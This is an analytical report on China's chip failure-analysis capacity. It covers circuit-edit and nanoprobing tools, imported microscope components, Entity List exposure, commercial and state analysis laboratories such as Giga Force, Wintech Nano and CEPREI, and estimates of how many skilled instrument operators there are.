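No Chinese company is known to sell a dedicated circuit-edit machine, though one may exist inside a research institute or a chip company. The lack would hamper Chinese chip designers, who need edits quickly and often. A state laboratory could instead use an imported dual-beam with the right gases, but the finest wires on an advanced chip would be difficult to edit with either kind of instrument.

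### Nanoprobers

Thermo Fisher and Hitachi sell complete nanoprobers, while Kleindiek of Germany and Imina of Switzerland sell needle sets for existing SEMs. These companies probably supplied most of the nanoprobers in China, though it is unclear how many each has delivered. American export rules are less likely to stop Kleindiek or Imina than Thermo Fisher from selling to a listed institute.

Some Chinese laboratories can make simple electrical measurements without a nanoprober. The manipulators on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Auriga, for example, can test electrical properties as well as move samples, which is useful for a nanowire or an isolated device. A transistor on a finished chip is much harder to test because the engineer has to place at least three needles at once, on the source, drain and gate.

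CIQTEK's manipulator for the DB550 is a single needle for lifting out lamellae and falls well short of a nanoprober. Piezo drives move it along three axes with an accuracy of 10 nm or better, which in principle is enough to hit a contact on a chip with a 51 nm gate pitch. But CIQTEK gives no drift rate or electrical specification for it. Fujian University of Technology's specification allows its lift-out system to drift by 50 nm a minute, which would move a needle from one gate to the next in about a minute.

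Chinese companies may well be able to build a nanoprober, since CIQTEK already makes piezo-driven manipulators and SEMs that resolve about 1 nm at low voltage. They would still need sharp, durable needles, low drift and an SEM beam gentle enough not to change the transistor during the test. The market is also small, so a company would struggle to recover its costs without a grant. It is unclear whether any Chinese firm has a working nanoprober. If none does, Chinese laboratories depend more on imports for nanoprobers than for any electron microscope except perhaps the aberration-corrected TEM.

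### Electrical fault-isolation tools

The optical instruments that first locate a fault come mainly from Hamamatsu of Japan and Thermo Fisher. These instruments have no main part as specialized as an electron column, so a Chinese version seems more achievable than a Chinese nanoprober. It is unclear whether any Chinese optical instrument of this kind already works on 7 nm chips. Giga Force says it imports most of its instruments for chip work but doesn't break this down by type of tool.

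CIQTEK may have an unusual alternative in the magnetic sensor it has developed, which is based on defects in diamond. Its agreement with Giga Force lists quantum sensors, high-speed SEMs and dual-beams as products that could replace imports in the chip industry. Current running through a short circuit produces a magnetic field, so scanning the field above a chip could show where the current goes. The image blurs as the sensor gets further from the wire, so the method would probably locate a fault to within micrometres in a complete chip. The agreement doesn't mention either company trying this.

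An ordinary SEM can also find some faults once the engineer has removed the upper layers, because a wire that has lost its connection charges under the beam and looks brighter or darker than a connected one. CIQTEK's low-voltage SEMs should show this difference. The method works for a broken wire or a short to ground, but it will miss a transistor that switches on but carries slightly too little current.

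## Foreign parts inside Chinese-made instruments

Chinese companies design and assemble their own electron microscopes but probably still import some of the parts, most likely the electron emitter (the fine tip that emits the electrons), the detectors, the X-ray analyser and the precision chips in the power supplies. In May 2024 the United States added the university that CIQTEK grew out of to the Entity List, but not CIQTEK itself.

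Makers rarely publish where they buy their parts, so the table shows who sells each part of a dual-beam, not what is inside any particular Chinese instrument.

| Part | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese alternatives | Likely cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron emitter | Denka (Japan), Thermo Fisher, Applied Physics Technologies (US) | Small specialists such as Dashu Technology in Beijing | Less predictable life and beam current |
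| Gallium ion source | Thermo Fisher, Orsay Physics (France) | Small specialists, including Dashu | Shorter life, less steady cutting |
| Lenses | Most makers build their own; CEOS (Germany) sells aberration correctors | Makers' own lenses; no corrector on sale | Small for ordinary lenses, large for correctors |
| High-voltage supply | Spellman (US), Heinzinger (Germany), Matsusada (Japan) | Wisman, Dongwen, makers' own designs | More drift and ripple |
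| Vacuum pumps | Pfeiffer and Leybold (Germany), Edwards (UK), Agilent (US) | KYKY | More vibration or maintenance |
| Sample stage | Physik Instrumente and SmarAct (Germany) | CoreMorrow, makers' own designs | More drift |
| Detectors and cameras | Hamamatsu (Japan), PNDetector (Germany), Gatan (US) | North Night Vision for light sensors, Bioland for a camera | Weaker signal, slower imaging |
| X-ray analyser | Oxford Instruments (UK), Bruker (Germany), EDAX (US) | No established supplier identified | Less reliable element maps |
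| Control electronics and software | Analog Devices, Texas Instruments and AMD (US) for chips | Makers' own software, GigaDevice for memory | Less precise control of the beam |

### Electron and ion sources

A Schottky emitter is a needle of crystalline tungsten with a tip less than a micrometre across. A coating of zirconium oxide helps electrons escape, and the needle runs at about 1,500°C in a very good vacuum. The materials cost little, but making every needle alike is hard because a tip that changes shape in use makes the beam current drift. Denka has sold emitters for decades and knows how long they last. A new Chinese supplier can show that an emitter works on delivery, but it needs years to show that its emitters last reliably.

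The usual ion source is a needle wetted with liquid gallium. A strong electric field pulls the metal into a sharp cone, which emits ions from its tip. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium, so supply of the metal is not a constraint. Steady emission depends on how evenly the gallium coats the needle and how clean it stays.

Chinese electron emitters could also help companies on the US Entity List, such as SMIC and Huawei, keep their older American microscopes running, because an emitter wears out long before the column around it. A Chinese replacement has to fit the foreign gun exactly and run at the gun's operating voltages, but making one is probably easier than building a whole microscope.

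### Lenses, power supplies and chips

The main difficulty in making ordinary magnetic lenses is design and machining. The iron parts nearest the beam have to be extremely round, or the lens focuses differently in different directions. Chinese makers can evidently make these parts well enough to reach the resolutions they publish.

CEOS, a company in Heidelberg, supplies aberration correctors to several of the world's leading TEM makers. Suzhou Bozhon, which plans to make an aberration-corrected TEM, would have to develop its own corrector or buy one from CEOS, and the German government could refuse an export licence for the purchase.

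A high-voltage supply has to hold its output steady to a few parts per million, which it does by comparing a small fraction of the output with a reference voltage and correcting any difference. The supply can be no steadier than that reference and the resistors that divide the output. The best-known reference chips come from Analog Devices and the best-known resistors for this work come from Vishay, both American companies. A Chinese team can therefore design and build the whole supply and still depend on a few American parts worth perhaps a few thousand yuan.

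GigaDevice's agreement with CIQTEK suggests that CIQTEK depends on foreign chips to some extent. According to the agreement as quoted by Huatai, the two companies will gradually use more Chinese chips in high-end instruments to help CIQTEK gain more control over its supply chain. But GigaDevice will supply memory chips, which are easy to buy from several countries, rather than the references and converters that set the beam's precision.

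### Pumps, stages, detectors and X-ray analysers

Pumps are the easiest large item to replace. KYKY makes turbomolecular pumps, which use fast-spinning blades to maintain a high vacuum. GigaDevice has bought shares in 中科仪, a Shenyang company that makes dry pumps for chip plants. The main concern is vibration, because vibration far too weak to affect most other uses of a pump can blur an image at 1 nm.

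The best evidence that CIQTEK imports its stages, detectors and electron guns is its plan to work on all three with its customer BOE. A company rarely asks a customer to help develop parts that it already makes well. But CIQTEK may already make these parts and want better versions, so the plan doesn't prove that it imports them.

X-ray analysers seem to be the weakest area. Guangzhou University (2019) published an equipment list that includes the X-ray analyser used with SEMs and TEMs, with a note that domestic products could not meet the need. This is weak evidence, partly because it is old. The list also has the same note for a cable stripper and a crimping machine for cable ends, so whoever compiled it was probably quick to find Chinese products inadequate.

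Better evidence is that CIQTEK sells the X-ray detector as an option for the SEM5000X. Microscope makers commonly fit analysers from Oxford Instruments, Bruker or EDAX, which come with their own software. Switching would lose the most in the software, which has to separate elements whose X-ray energies nearly coincide, such as silicon and tungsten, both common in chips. But a laboratory may be able to move an analyser from an old microscope to a new one, so a listed institute with a good imported analyser would not necessarily need another.

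### What CIQTEK says it makes

At the launch of the TEM-F200, CIQTEK said it had developed the key units itself, including the high-voltage system, the electron-optical components and the software for control and analysis, according to *Китай запустил серийный выпуск электронного микроскопа с разрешением 0,1 нм*. This fits reasonably well with the agreements, since CIQTEK is looking for help with guns, detectors and stages. The "electron-optical components" could include the gun, but the emitter inside it could still come from Denka.

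The claim also covers only the TEM. CIQTEK's dual-beams need an ion source too and sell in a different price range, so the company may have chosen to buy different parts for them.

CIQTEK's prospectus is a better source than a launch announcement, because Chinese listing rules require a company to disclose its largest suppliers and its main risks. The company's August 2026 prospectus notice directs investors to the full document on the Shanghai exchange's website. But the supplier ranking goes by value, so a firm that sells CIQTEK a few hundred emitters a year would probably fall below the five largest. The discussion of risks is more likely to mention a part that CIQTEK can't replace.

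### Chinese instrument makers and the Entity List

Being placed on the US Entity List would matter to CIQTEK because it buys parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added 37 Chinese organizations, effective 9 May 2024. They include the University of Science and Technology of China, but not CIQTEK, Bioland, Suzhou Bozhon, Yidon, KYKY or Dongfang Jingyuan. The bureau accused the university of acquiring American goods to advance China's quantum technology, and of involvement in the country's nuclear programme.

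Under the published entries, officials must presume that they will refuse a licence. Goods already in transit could arrive without a licence until 10 June 2024. If CIQTEK received the same treatment, it would lose legal access to American pumps, chips and detectors. Denka and Orsay Physics could probably continue to supply it, provided their products contain little American technology.

In an earlier round, in November 2021, the United States listed a national laboratory in Hefei and two companies of the quantum-communications firm QuantumCTek, also for seeking American goods to support the Chinese military. CIQTEK was not among the Chinese names that etnet gave at the time.

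The Bureau of Industry and Security may have added CIQTEK to the list since May 2024. In March 2025 it added 80 organizations from China and several other countries, partly to restrict China's access to quantum technologies, according to its *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). CIQTEK sells quantum instruments, so it is an obvious candidate. etnet's *【大國博弈】美國制裁逾50個中國實體，指控其危害國安* (2025) names two companies from that round, Scikro Hong Kong and Scikro Shanghai. Both have "instruments" in their names, but neither is a known microscope maker. If the bureau listed Dongfang Jingyuan, it most likely did so in December 2024, when it added about 140 organizations, many of them makers of chip production equipment.

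The university's listing does not cover CIQTEK, and the suspended 50 percent rule would cover the company only if listed parties owned at least half of it. American suppliers still have reason to be cautious, because CIQTEK's customers include CAEP and Harbin Institute of Technology.

### The in-house claim for the TH-F120C

The strongest claim of independence concerns Bioland's TH-F120C, the 120-kilovolt microscope for frozen samples. According to Global Times, the research team says it developed all the critical components in-house, including the field-emission gun, the high-voltage supply, the current source for the lenses, a direct electron camera, the cryogenic sample system and the control software, which runs on Huawei's HarmonyOS.

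The team is the only source for its account, which state media repeated without independent testing. Parts of the account are plausible. Global Times cites a report in Science and Technology Daily that the team had limited access to imported key components and had to rebuild its development chain. If it couldn't buy an electron gun, it had good reason to build one. The direct electron camera is also plausible, because its sensor doesn't need an advanced chip process.

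The same newspaper's account of the earlier TH-F120 calls for some scepticism. In January 2024 it reported that China had mastered the "core technologies" of these microscopes, according to the South China Morning Post. If the team still had trouble with imported components after that, the earlier announcement probably left out some dependence on foreign parts, and the new one could too.

Global Times reports that the high-voltage supply delivers up to 120 kilovolts and between 0 and 10 amperes. The amperage is clearly wrong, because an electron gun needs only a fraction of a milliampere, and 10 amperes at 120 kilovolts would be 1.2 megawatts. The 10 amperes must belong to the current source for the lenses. This is presumably a journalist's mistake, but it shows that nobody checked the numbers closely.

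The team gives the stability of the high voltage as 2 ppm an hour and that of the lens current as within 1 ppm. To see what the first figure means, multiply it by the lens's chromatic aberration coefficient, which measures how far the focus moves when the electrons' energy changes. For a typical coefficient of 2 mm,

focus shift ≈ 2 mm × 2 / 1,000,000 = 4 nm an hour.

That is harmless. Biologists usually set the focus 1,000 nm or more away from its sharpest point to give frozen proteins enough contrast.

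Fluctuation during an exposure, which lasts seconds, limits fine detail, and buyers of demanding microscopes specify it directly. The Henan tender of 2023, published by 河南省政府采购网, required a high voltage that stays within 0.4 ppm, peak to peak, over a minute, and a main lens current that stays within 0.5 ppm. If the TH-F120C's voltage drifts steadily by 2 ppm an hour, it moves only 0.03 ppm in a minute, about a twelfth of what the tender allows. If it fluctuates within a 2 ppm band, it could move five times as much as the tender allows. The published figure fits both cases, so it doesn't show whether the supply matches the best imported ones.

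The team's images don't settle the matter either. By the information-limit formula given earlier, a 120-kilovolt microscope can show 0.23 nm detail if its focus spreads by no more than about 10 nm. The ordinary energy spread of a Schottky gun contributes about 5 nm. With a chromatic aberration coefficient of 2 mm and the claimed lens-current stability, the voltage could fluctuate by almost 4 ppm during an exposure and the microscope would still show stripes 0.23 nm apart. The images are good evidence that the gun, supply and lenses work together, but a supply half as stable would have produced them too.

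The larger uncertainty is what "developed in-house" covers. A team can design a gun around a Japanese emitter, or a power supply around an American reference chip, and truthfully say that it developed both. The named components do not include the vacuum pumps. Global Times says the team designed the electron optics "entirely through independent simulation", but does not say whose simulation software it used. Many electron-column designers use programs from Munro's Electron Beam Software, a British company.

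Bioland probably designed the components it names, and the microscope probably depends less on imports than earlier Chinese models did. It is much less certain that the emitter and the precision electronics are Chinese. A parts list or a teardown by an outside laboratory would show where those parts come from.

Any benefit to chip laboratories would probably come through CIQTEK. UA.News reports that it already makes the older TH-F120 for Bioland, so it is the obvious company to use the new gun and power supply in its own instruments.

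### An 80 percent domestic instrument with an imported emitter

The figures below are rough assumptions for a hypothetical dual-beam instrument whose components cost 2 million yuan. They illustrate how the procurement cost test would treat an imported emitter.

| Component | Cost in yuan | Place of manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Electron column, including the gun | 500,000 | China |
| Ion column, including the source | 400,000 | China |
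| Power supplies and control electronics | 350,000 | China |
| Chamber, frame and cables | 250,000 | China |
| Sample stage | 200,000 | China |
| Vacuum pumps | 180,000 | Abroad |
| Detectors | 120,000 | Abroad |

Chinese components cost 1.7 million yuan, or 85 percent of the total. If the gun contains a Japanese emitter that costs 30,000 yuan, the emitter still counts as Chinese under the two-level rule, so the share remains 85 percent.

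Tracing every part to its origin would hardly change the result. With the emitter counted as foreign, the domestic share is 83.5 percent. If the gallium source is also foreign and costs 20,000 yuan, the share falls to 82.5 percent, and another 40,000 yuan of American chips and resistors would lower it to 80.5 percent. The instrument would still pass an 80 percent test, but it could not produce an electron beam or an ion beam without foreign parts.

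Adding an imported X-ray analyser for 400,000 yuan would instead lower the domestic share to 71 percent. The instrument would then not qualify, even though it can cut and take pictures without the analyser.

Actual declarations would not reveal the emitter's origin either. For one group of products, the Shanghai supplier of chipmaking equipment listed 37 kinds of part made in Chinese factories, from heating elements to needle tips. It did not say which parts go into which products or which companies made them. The supplier's blanket figure of 80 percent also covers consumables for a course on electron sources.

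An emitter's low price means the cost test can miss it, and also makes it easy to stockpile. If a Chinese maker had 300 instruments in use and each needed one emitter a year, a year's supply would cost 9 million yuan at the price assumed here, or about 1.4 percent of CIQTEK's revenue in 2025. A five-year reserve would cost 45 million yuan. If the maker had built up such a reserve, export controls on emitters would take years to stop existing instruments. A laboratory with two dual-beams could keep enough spares in a drawer.

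## State reliability institutes and commercial failure-analysis laboratories

A Chinese chip company without its own laboratory can send a failed chip to a commercial one. Giga Force in Shanghai and Wintech Nano (胜科纳米) in Suzhou publish the most about themselves. Each says it has served thousands of customers, and Wintech Nano says it can work on chips as advanced as 3 nm. State institutes do similar work for the defence and space industries. They don't sell shares, so they don't have to publish accounts or customer lists, and much less is known about their instruments.

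### State institutes

The best-known state laboratory is the industry ministry's Fifth Electronics Research Institute in Guangzhou, usually called CEPREI. It dates from 1955 and tests whether electronic products will last, from single components to complete equipment. It also sells certification, calibration and failure analysis to companies, so it competes to some extent with the commercial laboratories. It houses a key laboratory for the reliability physics of electronic components, which studies how heat, voltage and radiation make parts fail.

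Much of the routine work on military and space components is destructive physical analysis. A laboratory takes a few working units from a batch, opens them and looks for cracks, weak bonds and contamination before anyone builds the rest into a satellite or missile. The Chinese military standard GJB 4027 sets out the procedure. The work uses some of the same equipment as failure analysis, including SEMs and cross-sectioning tools. Satellites and missiles mostly contain older, sturdier chips, so a laboratory could do this work for decades without examining a 7 nm transistor.

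CEPREI's researchers have also worked on newer chips, exposing 14 nm memory chips to neutrons and counting the stored bits that flipped. This shows an interest in fin transistors but is little evidence of failure-analysis skill, because the test leaves the chip intact. An institute with this mandate almost certainly owns dual-beams and TEMs. Whether it can probe a single transistor at 7 nm or 5 nm is unclear. Its researchers' papers are the best place to check, since they often name the instruments used.

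The defence electronics and space groups have their own component laboratories, and the United States has put several of their institutes on the Entity List. In August 2022 it added the 771 and 772 institutes of the space group CASC, which develop chips and computers for spacecraft, and the 43rd and 58th institutes of China Electronics Technology Group. These listings don't cover CEPREI, which belongs to the ministry rather than to either group. Checking whether CEPREI itself is listed requires searching for each of its names, including China Electronic Product Reliability and Environmental Testing Research Institute, which appears on many of its papers.

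### Giga Force and Wintech Nano

Giga Force, founded in 2008, analyses chips, makes the circuit boards that hold chips during testing, and tests chips in volume for manufacturers. Huatai, which vetted Giga Force as an investor in CIQTEK, reports that laboratory analysis brought in 424 million of Giga Force's 669 million yuan of revenue in 2025. Giga Force has more than 1,200 employees, with its headquarters in Shanghai and operations in Zhejiang, Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu.

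Wintech Nano began as a commercial laboratory that its founder opened in Singapore in 2004. He set up the Suzhou company in 2012, and it bought the Singapore business in 2017. The company's shares have traded in Shanghai since 25 March 2025, according to its 2025 accounts. It sells failure analysis, materials analysis (measuring the structure and composition of a sample, whether or not it is faulty) and reliability analysis. It has laboratories in Suzhou, Singapore, Nanjing, Fujian, Shenzhen, Qingdao and Beijing.

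| | Giga Force | Wintech Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 669 million yuan in 2025 | 239 million yuan in the first half of 2025 |
| Of which laboratory analysis | 424 million yuan | Nearly all |
| Net profit | 91 million yuan | 33 million yuan |
| Customers served to date | More than 3,000 | About 2,000 |
| Customers it names | SMIC, Huawei, ZTE, Qualcomm, JCET | Applied Materials, Qualcomm, Broadcom, JCET |

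Wintech Nano earned 153 million yuan from failure analysis and 79 million yuan from materials analysis in one half of 2025, according to the stockbroker's report *Labless 模式持续深化，技术迭代驱动成长* (吴 and 翟, 2025).

JCET packages and tests chips, so both customer lists run from design to packaging. The main difference is that Giga Force names two companies on the Entity List, while Wintech Nano advertises American customers. Companies choose which customers to name in investor documents, so Wintech Nano may well work for SMIC or Huawei too.

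Most of these customers probably send prototypes and test wafers. Wintech Nano says it mainly serves its customers' research and development. It promotes a "Labless" model, in which chip companies leave analysis to outside laboratories just as "fabless" companies leave manufacturing to foundries. This makes sense for a small design company, because a TEM costs over 10 million yuan and may sit idle most of the time. A foundry such as SMIC has its own laboratory and is more likely to send out overflow work or samples on which it wants a second opinion.

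The market is also much larger than these two companies. The consultancy JW Insights estimates that third-party chip analysis in China was worth 12.55 billion yuan in 2025 and will reach 18.15 billion in 2027, according to 胜科纳米's *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集资金使用可行性分析报告* (2026), in which Wintech Nano makes its case for selling new shares. The two companies together had about 7 percent of the 2025 market if Wintech Nano's revenue in the second half of the year matched the first. Their share is higher in the harder work of failure and materials analysis, where 周 and 赵 (2025), in *胜科纳米（688757.SH）*, put Wintech Nano's share alone at 7.86 percent in 2023.

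### How advanced are the chips they analyse?

Both brokers' reports say that Wintech Nano's analysis covers chip processes down to 3 nm. SMIC's most advanced known process is in the 7 nm class, so 3 nm samples would have to come from foreign foundries, either through Chinese companies that design chips for production abroad or through the Singapore laboratory's customers.

The claim to cover 3 nm is plausible but vague. A laboratory could make it after only cutting a lamella from a 3 nm chip and imaging it, which is much easier than landing probe needles on one of the chip's transistors. The brokers also rely heavily on what the company tells investors.

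Wintech Nano's revenue is better evidence. According to 吴 and 翟, about 74 percent of the revenue from its main business in the first half of 2025 came from advanced processes. 周 and 赵 put the share at nearly 80 percent for the first half of 2024. Chinese companies usually set the threshold for "advanced" somewhere between 28 nm and 14 nm, so these figures don't show how much of the work was on chips at 7 nm or below. But customers evidently paid well over 100 million yuan every six months for analysis of fairly modern chips.

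Total revenue grew by 29 percent while the share from advanced processes fell, so work on older chips must have grown faster. By a rough calculation, revenue from advanced processes rose by about a fifth and the rest by more than half. Chinese plants have been adding a lot of capacity at older nodes, which may explain part of the shift.

Giga Force does not specify a process node in the description that Huatai quotes. Its agreement with CIQTEK mentions solving problems in advanced-process chips and improving its abilities in that area, which suggests it does some work on them. It probably works on 7 nm chips, since SMIC and Huawei are customers, but either company could be sending it only power chips or circuit boards.

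### Instruments and spending

Wintech Nano divides its history into generations of what it calls production lines, each built around one technique:

1. Circuit edit
2. SEM imaging and cross-sections
3. TEM work to monitor and check manufacturing processes
4. Nanoprobing to check circuits
5. A further line, still in development

The fourth line is the most important for judging what Chinese laboratories can do. Customs data and university registers did not show how many nanoprobers China has, but Wintech Nano, in Suzhou, sells measurements of single transistors as a regular service. Its report lists transistor-level nanoprobing among its core technologies and says demand for the fourth and fifth lines is rising quickly. The first line also matters because it lets customers have a finished chip rewired in China without owning the equipment.

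The report doesn't count the instruments in each line, but it does give budgets for new ones. In April 2026 the company planned to raise up to 1.206 billion yuan for four projects:

| Project | Total cost | Equipment and installation |
|---|---|---|
| Suzhou headquarters expansion | 473 million yuan | 412 million yuan |
| New Qingdao laboratory | 505 million yuan | 288 million yuan |
| Singapore laboratory | 172 million yuan | 120 million yuan |
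| AI model for chip analysis | 82 million yuan | 39 million yuan |

The equipment for Suzhou and Qingdao comes to 700 million yuan, roughly a year and a half of revenue at the rate of early 2025. That would buy 50 TEMs at the 13.99 million yuan Henan Polytechnic University agreed to pay for its Talos, but the company will also buy cheaper items such as ovens and electrical testers, so the number of TEMs will be far smaller. Suzhou is the more relevant site for advanced chips, since the company intends to concentrate on its fourth and fifth lines there. Each project should take two years to build.

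In August 2026 Wintech Nano (胜科纳米) removed the Singapore laboratory from its share sale and reduced the amount it wants to raise, according to its *关于2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票预案及相关文件修订情况说明的公告* (2026). It said that waiting for approval to invest abroad could delay the sale, and that it would pay for the laboratory with its own and borrowed money. The expansion in Singapore may therefore be slower, but the company hasn't abandoned it. A Singapore laboratory can buy instruments without an export licence for mainland China, and customers can fly samples there. Neither filing mentions these advantages as a reason for the expansion.

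Giga Force told CIQTEK that most of its instruments for chip work are imported. Wintech Nano must also use mostly imported instruments, at least for the difficult steps. Suzhou Bozhon didn't ship its first commercial 200-kilovolt TEM until December 2025, so a laboratory analysing advanced chips earlier that year almost certainly relied on foreign TEMs. No Chinese company is known to sell a nanoprober.

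Wintech Nano's revenue gives a crude idea of how many dual-beams it might need. If all its revenue from failure and materials analysis in the first half of 2025 had come from lamellae at Westlake University's price of 6,000 yuan each, it would have made about 39,000, or some 210 a day. If each took two hours and the machines ran 20 hours a day, that would keep about 21 dual-beams busy. Much of the revenue came from TEM imaging, probing and other work, so the company would need fewer unless it charges much less than the university.

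A count by type of instrument would be better than this estimate. The prospectus for Wintech Nano's 2025 listing is the most likely place to find one, because Chinese companies have to describe their main equipment when they go public. Giga Force may soon provide another, since it has applied to list on ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for growth companies, and the exchange has accepted the application for review.

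### From the failed chip to the report

If one of the first units of a Shanghai company's new AI chip comes back from the foundry drawing too much current, the company might send it to a commercial laboratory with the test results and, if possible, a working unit for comparison. It may also have to share part of the design so that the engineers can identify the wires. Wintech Nano says customers prefer to stay with one laboratory for years because they worry about keeping such data secret.

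An engineer then plans the analysis. The order of the steps matters because most of the later ones are destructive, and Wintech Nano acknowledges that planning depends heavily on the experience of individual experts. Some faults need a special plan. To trace moisture that leaks into a package, for example, the company has a method that uses heavy water, in which deuterium, a rarer form of hydrogen, replaces the ordinary kind. The deuterium distinguishes water that entered during the test from moisture that was already there, which can show the path of the leak.

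To find the current leak, the laboratory would probably X-ray the package, open it, and power up the chip to look for a spot that gives off light or heat. It would then do the ion-beam work. Thermo Fisher says most failure analysis now needs some ion-beam work, and recommends argon for fast cross-sections in addition to the usual xenon and gallium. A laboratory that follows this advice needs at least two kinds of dual-beam microscope.

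After nanoprobing identifies the worst transistor, the engineer cuts a lamella through it and examines it in a TEM. The cause might be a thin spot in the gate insulator. The designer then has to decide whether to change the design or complain to the foundry. If the two disagree, an outside laboratory's finding is useful because the laboratory has no stake in who is to blame.

The last step is a report containing the images, measurements and a conclusion. Wintech Nano says engineers still identify defects and take measurements largely by hand, and that repetitive report writing adds to the delay. Its planned AI system would help with each stage, from reading the customer's request to drafting the report. The company is also developing software to schedule work across instruments, which could save more time than automated drafting if samples wait days for a TEM.

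Giga Force has 145 test methods accredited by CNAS, China's national accreditation body, and 60 under CMA, the licence that a Chinese laboratory needs to issue test reports with legal force. Accreditation matters in a lawsuit or a dispute with a supplier, but it makes little difference to an engineer who only wants to fix a prototype.

According to Wintech Nano's fundraising report, customers want results so quickly that a laboratory can serve only a limited area around it, so the company keeps opening new ones. The report gives no typical turnaround or price. The demand for nearby laboratories suggests that turnaround is usually days, since an extra day for shipping would hardly matter in a job that took months. The best guide to price is Westlake's 6,000 yuan, which covers only the lamella. A full investigation with nanoprobing and several lamellae would presumably cost tens of thousands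 of yuan.

### Other commercial laboratories

Two of the best-known competitors, MA-tek and iST, come from Hsinchu, Taiwan. MA-tek runs laboratories on the mainland, including one in Shanghai. iST sold control of its Shanghai business to Sushi Testing, a Suzhou company, which now runs it as Sushi iST. Both Taiwanese companies built their businesses serving Taiwan's chip industry, so they probably brought experience of more advanced processes than most mainland laboratories had at the time.

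Sushi Testing makes vibration-testing machines, and its traditional customers include aerospace companies. GRG Metrology & Test, a listed company controlled by a state-owned group in Guangzhou, tests chips as well as military and aerospace equipment. The line between state and commercial work is therefore less clear than the examples of CEPREI and Wintech Nano suggest.

### Links between the two sides

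The strongest evidence on ownership is the list of Giga Force's 47 direct shareholders in Huatai's report, which doesn't include CEPREI or the defence and space groups. The founder, Zheng Zhaohui, and his sister control 36.38 percent of the votes, and two chip designers and a circuit-board maker hold small stakes. Some state money comes in through investment funds. Two run by Cinda Capital, part of a state-owned financial group, hold 3.6 percent between them, and one run by Yufu Capital, which belongs to the Chongqing government, holds 2 percent. These ordinary minority investments don't suggest that a state laboratory directs the company's work. The list doesn't name all the investors behind the funds, so CEPREI or the defence and space groups could still hold an indirect stake.

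Giga Force is also connected to the industry ministry, which runs CEPREI and has named the company a "little giant". Thousands of specialized smaller companies have received this award, which can bring subsidies but doesn't make a company part of the ministry's research system.

Wintech Nano says its customers include universities and research institutes, including leading ones in China and abroad, but its fundraising report doesn't name them. A defence institute could be among them. That would be risky because Wintech Nano also works for Applied Materials and Broadcom, and American clients might leave if the relationship became public. Giga Force already names SMIC and Huawei as customers, so it has less to lose from being associated with a company on an export-control list. Its main risk would be getting listed itself, which could cut off spare parts for its imported instruments.

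Shared customers are the other basis for inferring a link between the state institutes and the commercial laboratories. Huawei could send chips to both Giga Force and CEPREI, and engineers at each would learn something about the same process. But customers guard their designs and have no reason to show one laboratory the other's results. Knowledge passing between them is more likely to be general skill, carried by engineers who change jobs.

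## The people who operate the instruments

China probably has tens of thousands of people who regularly use an electron microscope, and several thousand who can cut a lamella without help. Perhaps one or two thousand do this kind of skilled work on chips for a living. No official count seems to exist, so these estimates are based on instrument numbers and a few company figures. A university can teach someone to cut an ordinary lamella in a month or two. Learning to do it reliably on a 5 nm chip takes longer and mostly happens inside companies, which rarely publish how they train people.

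### Conference attendance

Attendance at the Chinese Electron Microscopy Society's national conference gives a rough idea of how the field has grown. Ohnuki's *中国の顕微鏡研究の新しい潮流* (2016), by a Japanese professor who had just moved to a Beijing university, puts attendance in 2016 at more than 700. CIQTEK, a supplier, puts it at nearly 2,000 in 2024, including suppliers' representatives. Tescan's *2026 National Conference on Electron Microscopy*, an exhibitor's notice, lists an expected attendance of about 2,000 for October 2026. Attendance therefore almost tripled in eight years and may since have levelled off.

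Few of these people are likely to be chip analysts. Gatan's *2025 China Electron Microscopy Society National EM Meeting* lists 15 sub-forums for that year's meeting, all in materials science and life sciences. The 2026 programme had 16 sessions, one of them on FIB in materials science. If 2,000 people were spread evenly across the sessions, about 125 attended that one. Many operators also don't attend the meeting, since a laboratory may send its professor rather than its technician.

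The biologists have their own meetings. China Daily's *Ninth National Symposium on Cryo-EM and Structural Biology held in Harbin* (2025) reports over 400 participants. China Daily's *Conference on electron microscopy held* (2023) reports more than 300 at a December 2022 meeting of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' microscopy association, plus 2,560 online viewers. Some attendees probably also go to the national conference, so adding the figures would count them twice.

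The society does not appear to publish its membership. It has had a focused ion beam committee since at least 2012, when *Prof. Zhiwei Shan was elected the standing director* (Penghan, 2012) reported the election of the committee's director, Zhiwei Shan, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University.

Henan Zhongjingkeyi Technology, which makes the grids and mounts that hold samples, gives a much larger figure. In Peking University's *EMCN*, an exhibitor profile for an October 2026 conference, it claims over 100,000 users in China. The company dates from 2006, so its total may include people who stopped using a microscope years ago.

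### Estimating the number of operators

The number of instruments is a better starting point. The earlier estimates add up to about 8,000: 3,000 TEMs, 4,000 SEMs and roughly 1,000 dual-beams.

| Group | Assumption | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Regular users of an electron microscope | Five per instrument | 40,000 |
| Staff engineers at university centres | Universities own half the instruments, and one engineer looks after two | 2,000 |
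| People who can cut a lamella alone | Five per dual-beam, for 500 to 2,000 dual-beams | 2,500–10,000 |
| Skilled operators at Giga Force and Wintech Nano | A quarter to a half of about 1,600 laboratory staff | 400–800 |

The assumptions are guesses, and the number of users per instrument matters most. Westlake University trains only one person from each research group on its Helios 5 UX dual-beam, so a machine that 20 groups share could have 20 qualified users, while one in a small company might have two.

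The last row starts from Giga Force's headcount of more than 1,200. Laboratory analysis brings in 63 percent of its revenue, so perhaps 760 people work on it. Wintech Nano would have about 860 employees if it earned as much per head as Giga Force does. Many of these people prepare samples, run electrical tests or sell services. Even 400 skilled operators may be too many. By the earlier estimate, Wintech Nano might need 21 dual-beams, which would keep only about 50 people busy a day on eight-hour shifts. But adding chip plants' own laboratories and the other commercial ones could double or triple the total.

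### How universities train operators

Students can finish a course on dual-beam microscopes without learning to operate one. Lanzhou University's *双束电镜原理及应用* (2024) is the syllabus for a 36-hour elective with 32 hours of lectures. Four hours cover chips, including how to find a faulty circuit from its brightness in an SEM image and how to cut a cross-section. The course ends with three hours at the instrument on making a TEM sample. The Institute of Physics in Beijing gave about 20 two-hour lectures on electron microscopy in spring 2025, one of them on sample preparation, according to its timetable, *《电子显微学》课程时间安排* (2025).

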